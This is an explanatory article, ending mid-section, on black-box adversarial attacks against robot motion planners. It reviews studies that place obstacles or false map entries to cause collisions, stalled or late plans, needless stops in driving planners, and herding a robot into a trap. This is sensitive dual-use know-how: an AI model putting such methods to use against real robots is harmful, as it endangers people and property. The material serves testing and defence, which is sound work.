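# Black-box adversarial attacks on robot motion planners

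## How a motion planner works and why one obstacle can make it fail

A motion planner is software that computes a collision-free path or trajectory from a robot's current state to its goal. A path is a curve through space, and a trajectory also specifies when the robot reaches each point on it. An adversarial attack on a planner changes the robot's surroundings rather than its code or sensors. A person, another robot or a test program places an obstacle where the planner is likely to fail. The attack is black-box if the adversary cannot see the planner's code, cost function or gradients. In the strictest case, the adversary can observe only the robot's visible movements and surroundings. Engineers can run the same procedure in simulation on their own planner to find the arrangements of obstacles that make it fail.

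Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, carried out such an attack in simulation on two drone planners. Many planners work by minimising a function that depends on the positions of the obstacles. An attacker who moves an obstacle therefore changes the problem the planner has to solve, and can make it harder without touching the robot. How much harder depends on how the planner solves it.

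### Planning, and planning again

A planner takes in the robot's current state (its position and, for a fast robot, its velocity and acceleration), a goal, a map of the obstacles, and the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. It returns a trajectory or reports that it found none. Many planners read the obstacles from a distance field, a grid that holds the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle surface. *CHOMP* makes these distances negative inside an obstacle and positive outside, so that even inside an obstacle the field has a slope that leads out.

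A robot usually has to replan during a run because its sensors have limited range and things move. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Efficient Quadrotor Trajectory Generation for Fast Autonomous Flight*, built the drone planner Fast to replan whenever the current trajectory runs into a newly detected obstacle, and also at fixed intervals. Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Local Exploration for Replanning in Cluttered Unknown Environments for Micro-Aerial Vehicles*, flew a drone through an office and a forest with four rounds of mapping and planning a second. At the drone's average speed of one metre a second, a 45-metre flight takes about 180 rounds. Each round is a new planning problem based on the obstacles' current positions, so an adversary that travels with the robot gets four chances a second to make the planner fail.

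### Five families of planner

Optimisation-based planners start with a first guess, often a straight line, and improve it step by step to lower a cost function. CHOMP can start from a guess that runs through an obstacle. Loco, a drone planner inspired by CHOMP, describes the trajectory as a chain of polynomials, and Fast uses a B-spline, a smooth curve shaped by control points. These planners compute smooth trajectories quickly, but *TCBiRRT* (2026), a paper on space manipulators, notes that they depend on the first guess, may not find a path even when one exists, and succeed less often in clutter.

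Sampling-based planners draw random robot configurations and connect the collision-free ones into a path. RRT grows a tree outward from the start, while PRM builds a network. With both, the probability of finding a path, if one exists, approaches one as the number of samples grows. *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2011) proved that the widely used versions converge to suboptimal paths, and introduced PRM* and RRT*, whose paths converge to the optimum.

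Grid search divides space into cells, and A* expands them in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. With a suitable estimate, it finds the lowest-cost route on the grid or shows that none exists, but *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (2020) points out that this guarantee holds only up to the grid's resolution. In tests by Fast's developers, the A*-style search that forms its first stage always found a path with 0.2-metre cells, but did so in only 77.8% of cases with one-metre cells.

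Reactive planners compute the robot's next movement rather than a complete path. In a potential field, the goal attracts the robot, and each obstacle within a set range repels it with a force that grows as the robot gets closer. The dynamic-window approach simulates a sample of possible velocities and scores each for heading, clearance and speed. *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) identifies local minima as a major drawback of potential fields.

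Learned planners replace the search with a model, usually a neural network, trained on examples of good motion. Li and colleagues note that a trained model generally produces one fixed output for each situation. Its running time hardly varies, but training alone guarantees nothing about how the planner will behave in situations unlike the examples.

### What an optimisation-based planner minimises

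Vemprala and Kapoor aimed their attack at the optimisation-based family. They write the task of such a planner as

x* = arg min over x of [ w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a) ].

Here x represents the numbers that describe the trajectory, and a represents the obstacles, which the robot cannot influence. J_d is high when the motion is jerky, and J_c is high when the trajectory touches or comes too close to an obstacle. The weights w_d and w_c determine how much clearance the planner gives up for smoother motion.

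Planners define these two terms differently. In CHOMP, J_d is a sum of squared derivatives such as velocity and acceleration. The obstacle penalty is zero beyond a chosen clearance, grows quadratically within it, and rises linearly inside the obstacle. CHOMP adds up this penalty per metre of travel rather than per second, so a trajectory can't reduce its total penalty by speeding through the dangerous part. Oleynikova and colleagues, extending Loco, keep the same two terms and add a third that lets the end point shift a little away from the goal. Fast penalizes the square of the missing clearance at each control point and adds penalties for excessive velocity and acceleration. Its weights are 10 for smoothness, 0.8 for collision and 0.01 for the speed and acceleration limits, but the terms have different units, so the weights alone don't show which one dominates.

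The attack is possible because the planner chooses x but cannot choose a. An adversarial robot in the same space counts as an obstacle, so its position is one of the entries of a, and moving it changes the function the planner minimises. The smoothness term J_d does not contain a, so the adversary can affect it only indirectly, by placing the obstacle where the trajectory has to swerve, which increases J_d. The adversary can do this without breaking into the planner, but at first it does not know which positions do harm.

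### One obstacle on the straight line

A gradient-based solver repeatedly computes how small changes to the trajectory x would change the cost, then moves x in a direction that lowers it. It stops when no small change helps, usually at a local minimum, where the trajectory has a lower cost than all similar ones but possibly a much higher cost than a quite different one. A single obstacle between start and goal is enough to create two reasonable trajectories, one passing to its left and one to its right, with a barrier of high cost between them.

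Now take a round obstacle in the plane, with its centre exactly on the straight line from start to goal, and let that line be the first guess. CHOMP's update formula makes the outcome easy to work out. The formula keeps only the part of the obstacle's push that acts at right angles to the direction of travel, and adds a term for the curvature of the path. On a line through the centre of a disc, the push points along the line everywhere, so its sideways part is zero. A straight line has no curvature. At constant speed it is also the smoothest trajectory available, so the smoothness term contributes nothing either. The whole gradient vanishes, and the solver stops before it has moved, on a path through the middle of the obstacle. (At the exact centre the slope is undefined; a numerical estimate that compares the two sides gives zero.)

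This is an unstable balance point, so a small sideways shift of the obstacle breaks the tie. A wide obstacle traps the trajectory more reliably. Suppose a wall crosses the line at a right angle. In the half of the wall nearer the start, the closest free space is back towards the start, while in the other half it is onward towards the goal. The distance field therefore pushes neighbouring pieces of the trajectory in opposite directions, and pushes neither towards the end of the wall, where the trajectory could go round.

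In *Robust Real-time UAV Replanning Using Guided Gradient-based Optimization and Topological Paths*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2019) trace typical failures of drone planners to colliding trajectories that cross a "valley" or "ridge" of the distance field. These are places equally far from two nearby surfaces, where the direction in which the planner pushes the trajectory changes abruptly. Complex surroundings contain many of them. The planner STOMP partly avoids the problem by randomly sampling neighbouring trajectories, but Zhou and colleagues judge this computationally intensive.

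Vemprala and Kapoor mapped how the position of one obstacle affects a gradient-based planner. In a two-dimensional problem with a fixed start and goal, they considered a single obstacle in each cell of a grid and recorded how the planner performed. The planner failed outright with the obstacle in some cells, which they attribute to ambiguous gradients. With the obstacle in certain others, it succeeded only after many iterations. The map covers one small problem, so it shows that a single obstacle can slow the planner or make it fail, but not how often this would happen in practice.

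Tests in random clutter show roughly how often planners fail without an adversary. Zhou and colleagues ran 500 replanning tasks at each of three obstacle densities. The planner from *Real-Time Trajectory Replanning for MAVs using Uniform B-splines and 3D Circular Buffer* (Usenko, 2017) succeeded in 88.0% of tasks at the lowest density and 78.8% at the highest. Another gradient-based planner succeeded in 90.4% and 82.6%. Both had 15 milliseconds for each task. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which first pulls the trajectory towards a collision-free guide path, succeeded in every task and took about 16 to 17 milliseconds.

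That perfect score shows that every task had a safe path, so the rival planners failed at tasks that could be solved. The benchmark does not separate planners that got stuck from planners that ran out of time, and its developers were comparing rivals with their own product. Still, the rates are broadly in line with other reports. *EGO-Planner* (2020) reports a success rate of around 70%, even with random restarts, for an earlier planner that, like Loco, uses polynomial trajectories. An adversary attacking planners like these is trying to find more cases of a kind of failure that already occurs by accident.

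### The condition number

Obstacles can also slow the solver down. Close to a minimum, a smooth cost function looks like a bowl. The eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, give the curvature along the bowl's main axes. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. A round bowl has κ = 1, and a long, narrow ravine has a high κ.

Gradient descent on an exact quadratic shows why the ravine is a problem. With a fixed step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error along an axis with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. A large η makes fast progress along the shallow axis but overshoots on the steep one, and beyond η = 2/λ_max the error there grows instead of shrinking. The best compromise is η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min). The error then shrinks by the factor (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) a step, which gives the following counts for a thousandfold reduction:

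| Condition number κ | Error left after one step | Steps to cut the error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8% | 35 |
| 100 | 98.0% | 346 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | about 3,450 |

The number of steps grows almost in proportion to κ.

It takes very little to see an obstacle carve such a ravine. Let a trajectory have one free waypoint between start and goal, and let its smoothness cost be half the squared distance from the waypoint to the midpoint of the straight line. That is a round bowl, with κ = 1. Now add an obstacle with a penalty of the kind Fast uses, w(R − d)², where d is the waypoint's distance from the obstacle's centre and R the distance at which the penalty sets in. If the centre lies at a distance s from the midpoint, with s smaller than R, the condition number at the new minimum works out as

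κ = 1 + 2wR/s.

With w = 5 and R = 1 metre, an obstacle half a metre off the midpoint gives κ = 21. At ten centimetres κ is 101, and at one centimetre it is 1,001. The steep axis points away from the obstacle, and the shallow one runs around it towards its better side. At s = 0 both sides are equally good and the shallow axis is completely flat, which is the same tie as with the round obstacle on the straight line. A real trajectory has many waypoints and no such simple formula, but the example shows how moving an obstacle a few centimetres can multiply the solver's work.

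These numbers may not fully carry over to real planners. CHOMP and some of its relatives use gradient descent with a fixed step size, according to *Optimal Motion Planning using Finite Fourier Series in a Learning-based Collision Field* (2023). But CHOMP also rescales each step with its smoothness matrix, which spreads a correction at one waypoint over the whole trajectory. Ratliff and colleagues expect this to speed up convergence roughly in proportion to the number of waypoints. The versions of Loco and Fast that Vemprala and Kapoor attacked use solvers such as BFGS, which estimate the curvature as they go and correct for it. Newton's method, which computes the curvature exactly, reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step for any κ, rounding errors aside.

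Vemprala and Kapoor write that a high condition number generally means poor convergence for Newton's method and BFGS as well as gradient descent. This is reliable for gradient descent but holds more loosely for the other two, on costs that are not exactly quadratic. CHOMP's cost may not have a Hessian everywhere. The condition number is best treated as a warning of difficulty, which the number of iterations measures directly. An outsider can compute neither, so Vemprala and Kapoor use the target robot's observed changes of direction instead.

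### Why a late plan can be as bad as none

The robot keeps moving while the planner computes. In the simulated forest flights of Oleynikova and colleagues, one round took about 42 milliseconds for mapping and 19 for optimisation, well within the 250 milliseconds available at four rounds a second. However, the worst case can be much slower than the average. Fast's path search with 0.2-metre cells took 1.8 milliseconds on average and 28.7 at worst, 16 times as long, in randomly generated scenes that were not designed to slow it down.

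Suppose one iteration of gradient descent takes 0.1 milliseconds. The thousandfold reduction then takes 3.5 milliseconds at κ = 10 and about 345 milliseconds at κ = 1,000. In 345 milliseconds, a drone flying at three metres a second, the speed limit in the tests of Fast's path search, travels more than a metre. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, the computation would stop after 150 of the 3,450 iterations needed at κ = 1,000.

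Vemprala and Kapoor note that deployed systems often have such a hard limit, which in effect caps the number of iterations. When the solver reaches the cap, the robot has an unfinished trajectory, which may still run through an obstacle, and the old one, which may hit whatever prompted the replanning. Its only other option is to brake, which works only if it has room to stop. Letting the solver finish doesn't always help either, because the new trajectory begins at the state the planner assumed for the robot. If the robot has already flown past that point, the planner has to start again from the new position, with less distance left before the obstacle.

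## Setting the adversary's access and the meaning of failure

Before searching for obstacle positions that make a planner fail, a tester has to decide what the adversary knows, what it can change and which outcome counts as a planner failure. Published studies differ so much in these choices that their attack success rates are hard to compare.

### Four kinds of access

An adversary with full knowledge, or white-box access, has the planner's code, cost function and gradients. It could compute the condition number directly and move an obstacle to raise it. *White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) includes a white-box method for a robot that disturbs another robot's obstacle avoidance. Developers have this access to their own planner, but few outsiders do.

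An adversary with query access can run the planner, or a copy of it, on problems of its choice, but can't inspect its internals. It can keep the start and goal fixed, shift one obstacle by ten centimetres, run the planner again and compare the results. It can also repeat one problem a hundred times, which matters for sampling-based planners because they draw different configurations on each run. Loco and Fast are open source, so an outsider who guesses that a drone uses one of them can experiment on a copy, though not necessarily with the drone's own settings.

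With observation-only access, the adversary sees the robot's movements and surroundings but can't submit planning problems at will. If the adversary is itself a robot in the same space, it can still probe the target by moving and observing the reaction. Li and colleagues' adversary does this by approaching the target from the front and from both sides to learn when it swerves. But the target moves on after each reaction, and the adversary can't put it back to try a slightly different position.

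In a fourth case, the adversary knows the robot's geometry but never runs the planner. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the adversary has a robot arm's kinematic model, which describes how its joints and links move, as well as its collision shape, the scene and the task. It works out which parts of the workspace the arm is most likely to need and puts boxes there. This adversary never sees a planned movement, so it knows less about the planner than an observer does, but it knows more about the robot's body. The four kinds of access therefore don't form a single ranking from strong to weak.

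### Means and goals

The adversary also needs a way to change the planning problem. It can use a moving robot, which can respond to the target but has a speed limit and has to avoid crashing. It can also place objects, which are cheap and need no control once they are in position but can't respond to the target.

An adversary can make a false entry in the robot's map without using a physical object, but only after breaking into the robot's software or communications. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes the adversary has done so. The adversary adds one obstacle to the cost map, the grid of penalties the planner uses for crossing each cell, and the robot detours around something that isn't there.

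Perception errors also leave the physical scene untouched. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) delete vehicles from the list that a driving planner receives, or shift and rotate them slightly. They do this in simulation to find which perception errors would be dangerous, and don't propose a way for an attacker to cause them on a road.

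The adversary's usual goals are a collision, no plan, a delay or a needless stop. A delay can mean that the planner takes too long to compute a trajectory, or that it promptly returns a long route. Szvoren and colleagues aim for the second kind, with an adversary that picks the obstacle position that most lengthens the path found by A*. A* still finds the best remaining route, but the robot arrives late because that route is longer.

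According to Szvoren and colleagues' summary, Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues pursue two of these goals in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (2024). In one attack, small changes to the surroundings leave the planner without a valid path. In the other, an obstacle sits where the robot's sensors can't detect it, so the planner returns a path that looks clear but leads to a collision.

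The adversary in Li and colleagues' work herds the target into a trap, such as a pothole or an area without communication. This goal fits none of the usual categories, and the target may avoid every obstacle it detects on the way to the trap.

| Study | Year | Access | Means | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemprala and Kapoor | 2020, revised 2021 | Observation-only, plus the whole map and the target's exact state | Moving robot, no faster than the target | Collision, or more solver iterations |
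| Li and colleagues | 2019, revised later | Observation-only, with noise-free sensing | Moving robot, faster than the target | Target enters a preset trap |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | 2023 | Query access in a simulator, plus the true scene | Errors in perception | A broken driving rule, such as a collision |
| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | Query access | Changes to the physical surroundings | No plan, or collision with an unseen obstacle |
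| Szvoren and colleagues | 2025 | Query access to A*, plus the map, start and goal | One false obstacle in the map | Later arrival |
| Tang and colleagues | 2026 | Robot geometry, scene and task, but no queries | Placed boxes | No plan |

### What "black-box" leaves open

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes white-box attacks as those that exploit full access to the model. "Black-box" then covers everything else, which is a very wide range for motion planners. Vemprala and Kapoor, Sadeghi and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all call their methods black-box.

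Vemprala and Kapoor's adversary can't see the target's cost function, but both robots have a complete map of the obstacles and know each other's state exactly. The target moves at constant speed. To model how it reacts, Vemprala and Kapoor ran multiple trials with a randomly placed obstacle. This is closer to query access than to passive observation, though they write that the adversary could build the model during the encounter.

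This set-up is useful for testing because the target has accurate locations for everything, so sensor errors can't explain its failures. But it overstates what a stranger's drone could do, since a real intruder would have to map the obstacles itself and estimate the target's position and velocity from a distance.

Li and colleagues assume that the adversary observes the target without noise. The adversary estimates the target's speed and heading from successive positions, which they suggest measuring as often as every 10 milliseconds. If each measured position is off by up to one centimetre, the distance between two positions may be off by up to two centimetres, which over 10 milliseconds gives a speed error of up to two metres a second. That could exceed the speed of a small wheeled robot. Measuring over longer intervals would reduce the error, but it would also make the target's swerve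 harder to detect.

They also assume that the adversary is faster than the target, so it can break off, overtake the target and approach again from another side. In Vemprala and Kapoor's simulation the adversary has no speed advantage, so once it falls behind a target that flies straight ahead, it can't get back in front.

Sadeghi and colleagues call a system black-box if its gradients are unavailable. Their search still runs the planner through the same driving scene repeatedly, with access to the recorded true position of every vehicle. A developer with a simulator can do that, but someone at the roadside can't. Whether such an attack threatens a particular robot depends on what the adversary knows about the scene and how many attempts it gets.

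### When no planner could have succeeded

A planner fails when it returns no path, a colliding path or a late path even though a safe path exists. If no safe path exists, as when a delivery robot is in a sealed room, the task is infeasible. An adversary may not care about the difference, because the robot can end up stuck in both cases. A tester has to distinguish them because a better planner can fix only planner failures.

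If an obstacle blocks the only corridor to the goal, a planner that reports no path is right. But a search that scores every missing path as a success will tend to produce such arrangements, because they defeat every planner. Szvoren and colleagues guard against this by choosing an obstacle too small to block the robot's path completely. Tang and colleagues keep their boxes at least 10 centimetres from the arm's starting position and from the goal region, so that the adversary can't win trivially. Yet they define a successful attack as one that leaves no valid path to any acceptable goal, so their adversary is still trying to make the task infeasible.

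If the obstacles leave a narrow gap and the planner doesn't find it within its time limit, the planner has failed, because a safe path exists. But the output looks the same as in the sealed corridor. As a rough example, a planner might draw 2,000 random configurations a second, with one in 100,000 falling in the gap and a single hit being enough to find a path. In five seconds it would draw 10,000 and have about a 90% chance of missing the gap. In five minutes it would draw 600,000, and the chance of missing would fall to about 0.25%. Real planners sample in more complex ways, but the same scene can appear blocked or easy depending on how long the tester waits.

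Tang and colleagues gave three sampling-based planners five seconds and a single attempt per run, with 500 runs for each combination of scene, planner and attack. With five boxes in place, no run succeeded, which they describe as complete occlusion. If the runs are independent, zero successes in 500 puts the chance of success per attempt below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That is strong evidence that the planners fail within five seconds, but it doesn't prove that no path exists, and a much longer run on the same scenes might find one. Whether a path exists may make no practical difference for an arm that has to act within five seconds, but it determines whether a faster planner would help.

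Proving that a task is feasible is easier than proving that it isn't. One safe path is enough to prove feasibility, even if a different planner takes an hour to find it. A timeout from a sampling-based planner doesn't prove infeasibility, because the planner may have missed a path that exists.

The time limit is therefore part of the definition of failure, and the tester should set it before testing, based on what the robot needs. Vemprala and Kapoor set their limit at the largest number of iterations the planner took in a sample trial without an adversary. If the planner exceeds this limit, the adversary has made its problem harder, but whether the plan would arrive too late for a real drone depends on the drone's processor and speed.

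In Sadeghi and colleagues' tests, a planner given wrong information may return a trajectory that is clear in the scene it received but leads to a collision in the true one. This counts as a planner failure under the definition because a safe path existed, although it may be better to fix the perception system. A tester who wants to examine the planner alone can give it the exact positions of all objects.

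### Needless stops for objects beside the road

A planner can fail without causing a collision or deciding slowly, for example by stopping a car on a clear road because of a box on the verge. A test that counts only collisions would miss this failure. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of failure in planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Their results describe software from 2022 and earlier, not the cars on the road today.

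The hard part is deciding when a stop is needless. Wan and colleagues wrote rules that they call planning invariants. Each combines a driving situation, a set of conditions on the surrounding objects and the behaviour that should follow. When a car is following a lane, for example, it should keep going if

- all static objects lie outside the lane,
- all pedestrians stay off the road and show no intention of entering it, and
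- all other vehicles are either following the car or irrelevant to its path.

They based the conditions on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, and erred on the side of caution.

The testing tool PlanFuzz starts from 40 traces of simulated driving in eight kinds of situation. It adds objects at random and corrects any that break the conditions, for instance by moving a box out of the lane to the nearest position beside it. It runs the planner on the result, keeps the arrangements that came closest to causing a needless stop, and varies them. The planner receives the exact position and size of each object, so the test excludes perception errors.

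PlanFuzz uses the planner's code to measure how close an arrangement came to causing a failure. For example, one of Apollo's checks compares the free width of the lane with the width of the car. The planner's output changes only when the lane becomes too narrow, but the difference between the two widths shrinks gradually as a box moves closer, so it can guide the search. The tester therefore needs the source code, while the adversary Wan and colleagues have in mind needs only everyday objects, such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, or a car to drive. A developer who restricts a test to the adversary's access may miss failures that are hard to discover without the code but easy to trigger.

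PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities across two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. Most came from overcautious decision rules, but one was a programming error. At a stop sign, for instance, Apollo waited for every road user on its list of earlier arrivals to leave. The list included bicycles parked off the road, which never left, so the car waited forever.

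In a comparison of search methods, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to expose a vulnerability, and 208 seconds without the measure of closeness. A general-purpose tool that mutates the planner's inputs found none of the nine vulnerabilities in 24 hours. These runs began from scenes that had already led PlanFuzz to a vulnerability, so they are better evidence of the value of guidance than of how long a fresh search would take.

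Apollo 5.0 also kept a fixed margin of 0.4 metres from static obstacles. In a city lane 2.7 metres wide, boxes just outside both edges reduce the usable width to 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres. Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked, and on a single-lane road the car stops permanently. Autoware's margin was 1.2 metres, which extended the problem to roads up to 4.35 metres wide. When Wan and colleagues ran the complete Autoware system in a simulator, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. They checked the code and confirmed that the car would never start moving again.

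Whether the Apollo case is a planner failure depends on how much clearance safety requires. The car would fit between the boxes with about 0.3 metres to spare on each side. If the minimum safe clearance is 0.4 metres, no safe path exists and the task is infeasible. Under Wan and colleagues' rule, objects outside the lane don't block it, so the stop is a failure. A tester has to set the required clearance independently of the planner, because a planner judged by its own margin would never count as too cautious. Autoware's case is less debatable because the road is 4.35 metres wide, and a car as wide as Apollo's would have more than a metre on each side even with the boxes right at the edges.

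## Turning observed movements into a measure of difficulty

An adversary that can only watch a robot has a list of positions and times, so it can't compute the condition number or count the solver's iterations. Before it can search for harmful obstacle positions, it has to turn that list into a number that increases with the difficulty of the planner's problem.

### From three positions to a turn

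Li and colleagues estimate the target's motion from three consecutive positions, measured at equal intervals. The first two give one velocity and the last two give another. Comparing the two velocities shows how much the robot has turned and whether it has sped up or braked.

Suppose the observer measures the robot's positions as (0, 0), (0.100, 0) and (0.199, 0.010) metres at intervals of 0.1 seconds. The first velocity is (1.00, 0) metres a second, with a heading of zero. The second is (0.99, 0.10), with a heading of arctan(0.10/0.99), or about 0.10 radians (6 degrees). The robot turned about 0.10 radians in 0.1 seconds, a turning rate of about 1 radian a second. Its speed fell only from 1.000 to 0.995 metres a second, so it swerved almost without braking.

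The turn appears as a one-centimetre difference in a single coordinate, so small measurement errors matter. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and the robot covers a distance L between measurements, the error in the turn is about √6 σ/L. In the example, a position error of one millimetre gives an error of 0.024 radians, a quarter of the turn. A position error of one centimetre gives 0.24 radians, more than twice the turn, so the observer could no longer tell a swerve from straight flight.

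The error falls with the square of the interval, so at 0.5 seconds the centimetre error produces a turning-rate error of about 0.1 radians a second instead of 2.4.

In a later version of their work, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (2019), Li, He and colleagues allow for Gaussian noise instead of assuming noise-free measurements, and suggest averaging over a longer interval. This hides short swerves. It also combines several decisions, because a robot typically updates its motion every 0.05 or 0.1 seconds, and the observer attributes their combined effect to the situation at the start of the interval.

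### The deviation angle

Vemprala and Kapoor reduce the target's movement to one number. They take the angle between its velocity under an obstacle configuration a and its nominal velocity, the one it would have without the disturbance, and write

∠(v(a), v⁰) ≈ κ(a),

where κ(a) is the condition number at the best trajectory for that configuration. An angle lies between 0 and π, while a condition number can be anything from 1 upwards, so the two can't be equal in any literal sense. A search needs only a ranking, though. The measure would do its job if the positions with the largest angles were also those with the largest condition numbers.

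Vemprala and Kapoor reason that if the target deviates a lot, a small change in the obstacles must be able to change the planner's output a lot. They take this sensitivity as a sign that the problem is ill-conditioned.

The nominal velocity is hard to measure because the target can't fly the same stretch with and without the obstacle at once. In their Gaussian process model of the planner, Vemprala and Kapoor instead used the angle between two successive velocities after one planning step, which requires only three positions. This angle matches the one between the nominal and actual velocities if the target was on its nominal course just before it reacted.

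Later in the manoeuvre, the target's deviation from its nominal course and the angle between its successive velocities can differ completely. Suppose the target passes the obstacle on a steady course 30 degrees off its nominal one. Its deviation is 30 degrees, but the angle between successive velocities is zero. When it turns back to its nominal course, that angle jumps to 30 degrees just as the deviation falls to zero. An adversary that records only successive angles would then record a strong effect for its current position, although the target is turning because it no longer needs to avoid the obstacle.

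### Why a large detour need not mean a hard problem

A little calculus shows how much of the argument holds. At the best trajectory x*, the gradient of the cost function f with respect to x is zero. If the obstacles move slightly, x* has to move so that the gradient stays zero, which gives

dx*/da = −H⁻¹ ∂²f/∂x∂a.

Here H is the Hessian, and the cross-derivative on the right describes how hard a small movement of the obstacle pushes on each part of the trajectory. Along an axis with curvature λ, the trajectory shifts by the push divided by λ. Flat directions therefore do produce large shifts, as Vemprala and Kapoor's intuition requires. (The formula assumes a smooth cost, an invertible Hessian and a solver that has reached the minimum.)

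The condition number, however, also depends on the curvature in the steepest direction. If one cost function has curvatures (1, 0.01) and another has (0.01, 0.01), a push of 0.01 along the second axis shifts the minimum by 1 in both, but their condition numbers are 100 and 1. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size is slow on the first and needs a single step on the second. A cost function with curvatures (100, 1) also has a condition number of 100, but the same push shifts its minimum by only 0.01.

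The trajectory with one free waypoint, for which κ = 1 + 2wR/s, shows what this means for an observed angle. As before, R is the reach of the obstacle's penalty, w is the penalty's weight, and s is the distance from the obstacle's centre to the midpoint of the straight line. The waypoint settles 2w(R − s)/(1 + 2w) from the midpoint, on the side away from the obstacle. The table assumes w = 5, an obstacle beside the line and a midpoint two metres ahead of the robot. Its last column gives how far the waypoint moves when the obstacle moves one millimetre parallel to the line.

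| R | s | Condition number | Detour | Deviation angle | Waypoint's movement per millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 50 cm | 21 | 45 cm | 13° | 0.9 mm |
| 1 m | 10 cm | 101 | 82 cm | 22° | 8 mm |
| 1 m | 1 cm | 1,001 | 90 cm | 24° | 90 mm |
| 2 m | 1 m | 21 | 91 cm | 24° | 0.9 mm |

For the obstacle with R = 1 metre, ranking the three positions by angle gives the right order. But as s falls from ten centimetres to one, the condition number grows tenfold while the angle grows by only two degrees, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide. The larger obstacle in the bottom row produces the same 24-degree angle with a condition number of only 21. That problem is easy, and the angle is large because the planner correctly made a wide detour around a wide obstacle.

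The last column tracks the condition number much more closely than the angle does. So in this example, the second step of Vemprala and Kapoor's argument, from sensitivity to poor conditioning, is sounder than the first, from a large deviation to sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity directly would require query access to repeat the encounter with the obstacle moved very slightly. Even sensitivity tracks the condition number here only because the steepest curvature is the same, 1 + 2w = 11, in every row.

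The condition number also depends on which numbers the planner uses to describe a trajectory, while the observed angle depends only on the path. In the earlier example with curvatures (1, 0.01), expressing the second coordinate in units ten times as large changes its curvature to 0.01 × 10² = 1. The condition number falls from 100 to 1, although the robot flies exactly the same path. This rescaling makes gradient descent much faster but doesn't affect exact Newton steps, which pass through the same physical trajectories in either set of units. Loco's polynomials and Fast's spline may therefore give quite different condition numbers for the same swerve.

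The angle can also be zero when the planner fails completely. This can happen when a round obstacle exactly on the straight line stops the solver before it has moved, or when the planner runs out of time and leaves the robot on its old course. An adversary looking for large angles would miss both cases unless it also recorded collisions. It would also miss a robot that brakes in a straight line, though Vemprala and Kapoor's constant-speed target never brakes.

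Vemprala and Kapoor support the measure with intuition and correlated behaviour rather than a derivation. In their planning trials, Loco's condition number occasionally rose to very high values when the adversary was attacking and stayed steadier without an adversary. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it directly by plotting the angle against the condition number for a range of obstacle positions. Comparing trials with and without the adversary also does not show that the choice of position mattered, since any extra obstacle nearby might have raised the condition number.

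An adversary that forces large detours could also succeed because a wide detour in a cluttered space takes the target closer to other obstacles. The attack could then work well even if the angle were a poor guide to the condition number.

A developer can settle this for their own planner by placing an obstacle at a few hundred positions, recording the angle, the condition number and the number of iterations for each, and checking whether the three measures give similar rankings of the positions. If the rankings differ, the number of iterations is the better measure of slowness, and the angle is useful only for finding out what an outsider could achieve.

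### Learning the reaction itself

Li and colleagues' adversary is meant to herd the target into a trap, which requires a prediction of where the target will go next if the adversary takes up a given position, not a measure of difficulty. They fit a model that predicts this movement directly, without assuming anything about how the planner computes it.

The adversary first works out the area in which the target responds to obstacles. Li and colleagues assume that an undisturbed target heads straight for its goal, so the target's first change of heading as the adversary approaches marks the edge of this area. Once the adversary is out of range, the target turns back towards its goal, and its new straight track points to the goal. Two such tracks from different places are enough to locate the goal if the measurements are perfect. With noisy measurements, the adversary takes the least-squares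 solution from several tracks.

It then collects pairs of situations and the target's reactions to them. Six numbers describe each situation: the target's heading relative to the goal, two components of its velocity, its acceleration, and the distance and bearing between the two robots. The reaction consists of the distance the target covers in the next interval and its change of heading. Including the distance means the data can show braking as well as turning.

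Support vector regression fits the avoidance rule to these pairs. It ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance ε and penalises larger ones in proportion to the excess. It balances this penalty against a second one that favours a flat function, so the fitted rule doesn't follow every small measurement error. Li and colleagues chose the method because it works well for nonlinear relations when data are limited. In its standard form, it gives one prediction for each situation without indicating how reliable it is.

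Li and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation on wheeled robots that used the dynamic-window approach and on omnidirectional robots that used potential fields. A crude adversary that predicted the target's next move and tried to keep pushing it to one side could not do so for long. They attributed this failure partly to the lack of a plan for where the adversary should go next and partly to prediction errors that accumulated.

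An adversary that used the learned model to compare many possible next positions drove the target into the trap in 89 steps for one trap location and 296 for a more distant one. In a second strategy, the adversary stood still whenever the target was already moving the right way. It was active in only 20 of 169 steps for the nearer trap and 78 of 509 for the farther one.

These are single illustrative runs, so they show that the model can be good enough for herding but not how often it is. They also do not support a comparison between avoidance methods. Li and colleagues attribute the 169-step run to a robot using potential fields in the first version of the paper, but attribute the same step count and path length to a robot using the dynamic-window approach in the later version.

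### Trials with real robots

The later version adds trials with small wheeled robots in a five-by-three-metre space. Cameras on the laboratory ceiling tracked a code pattern on top of each robot. The target's top speed was about 22 centimetres a second, half the adversary's.

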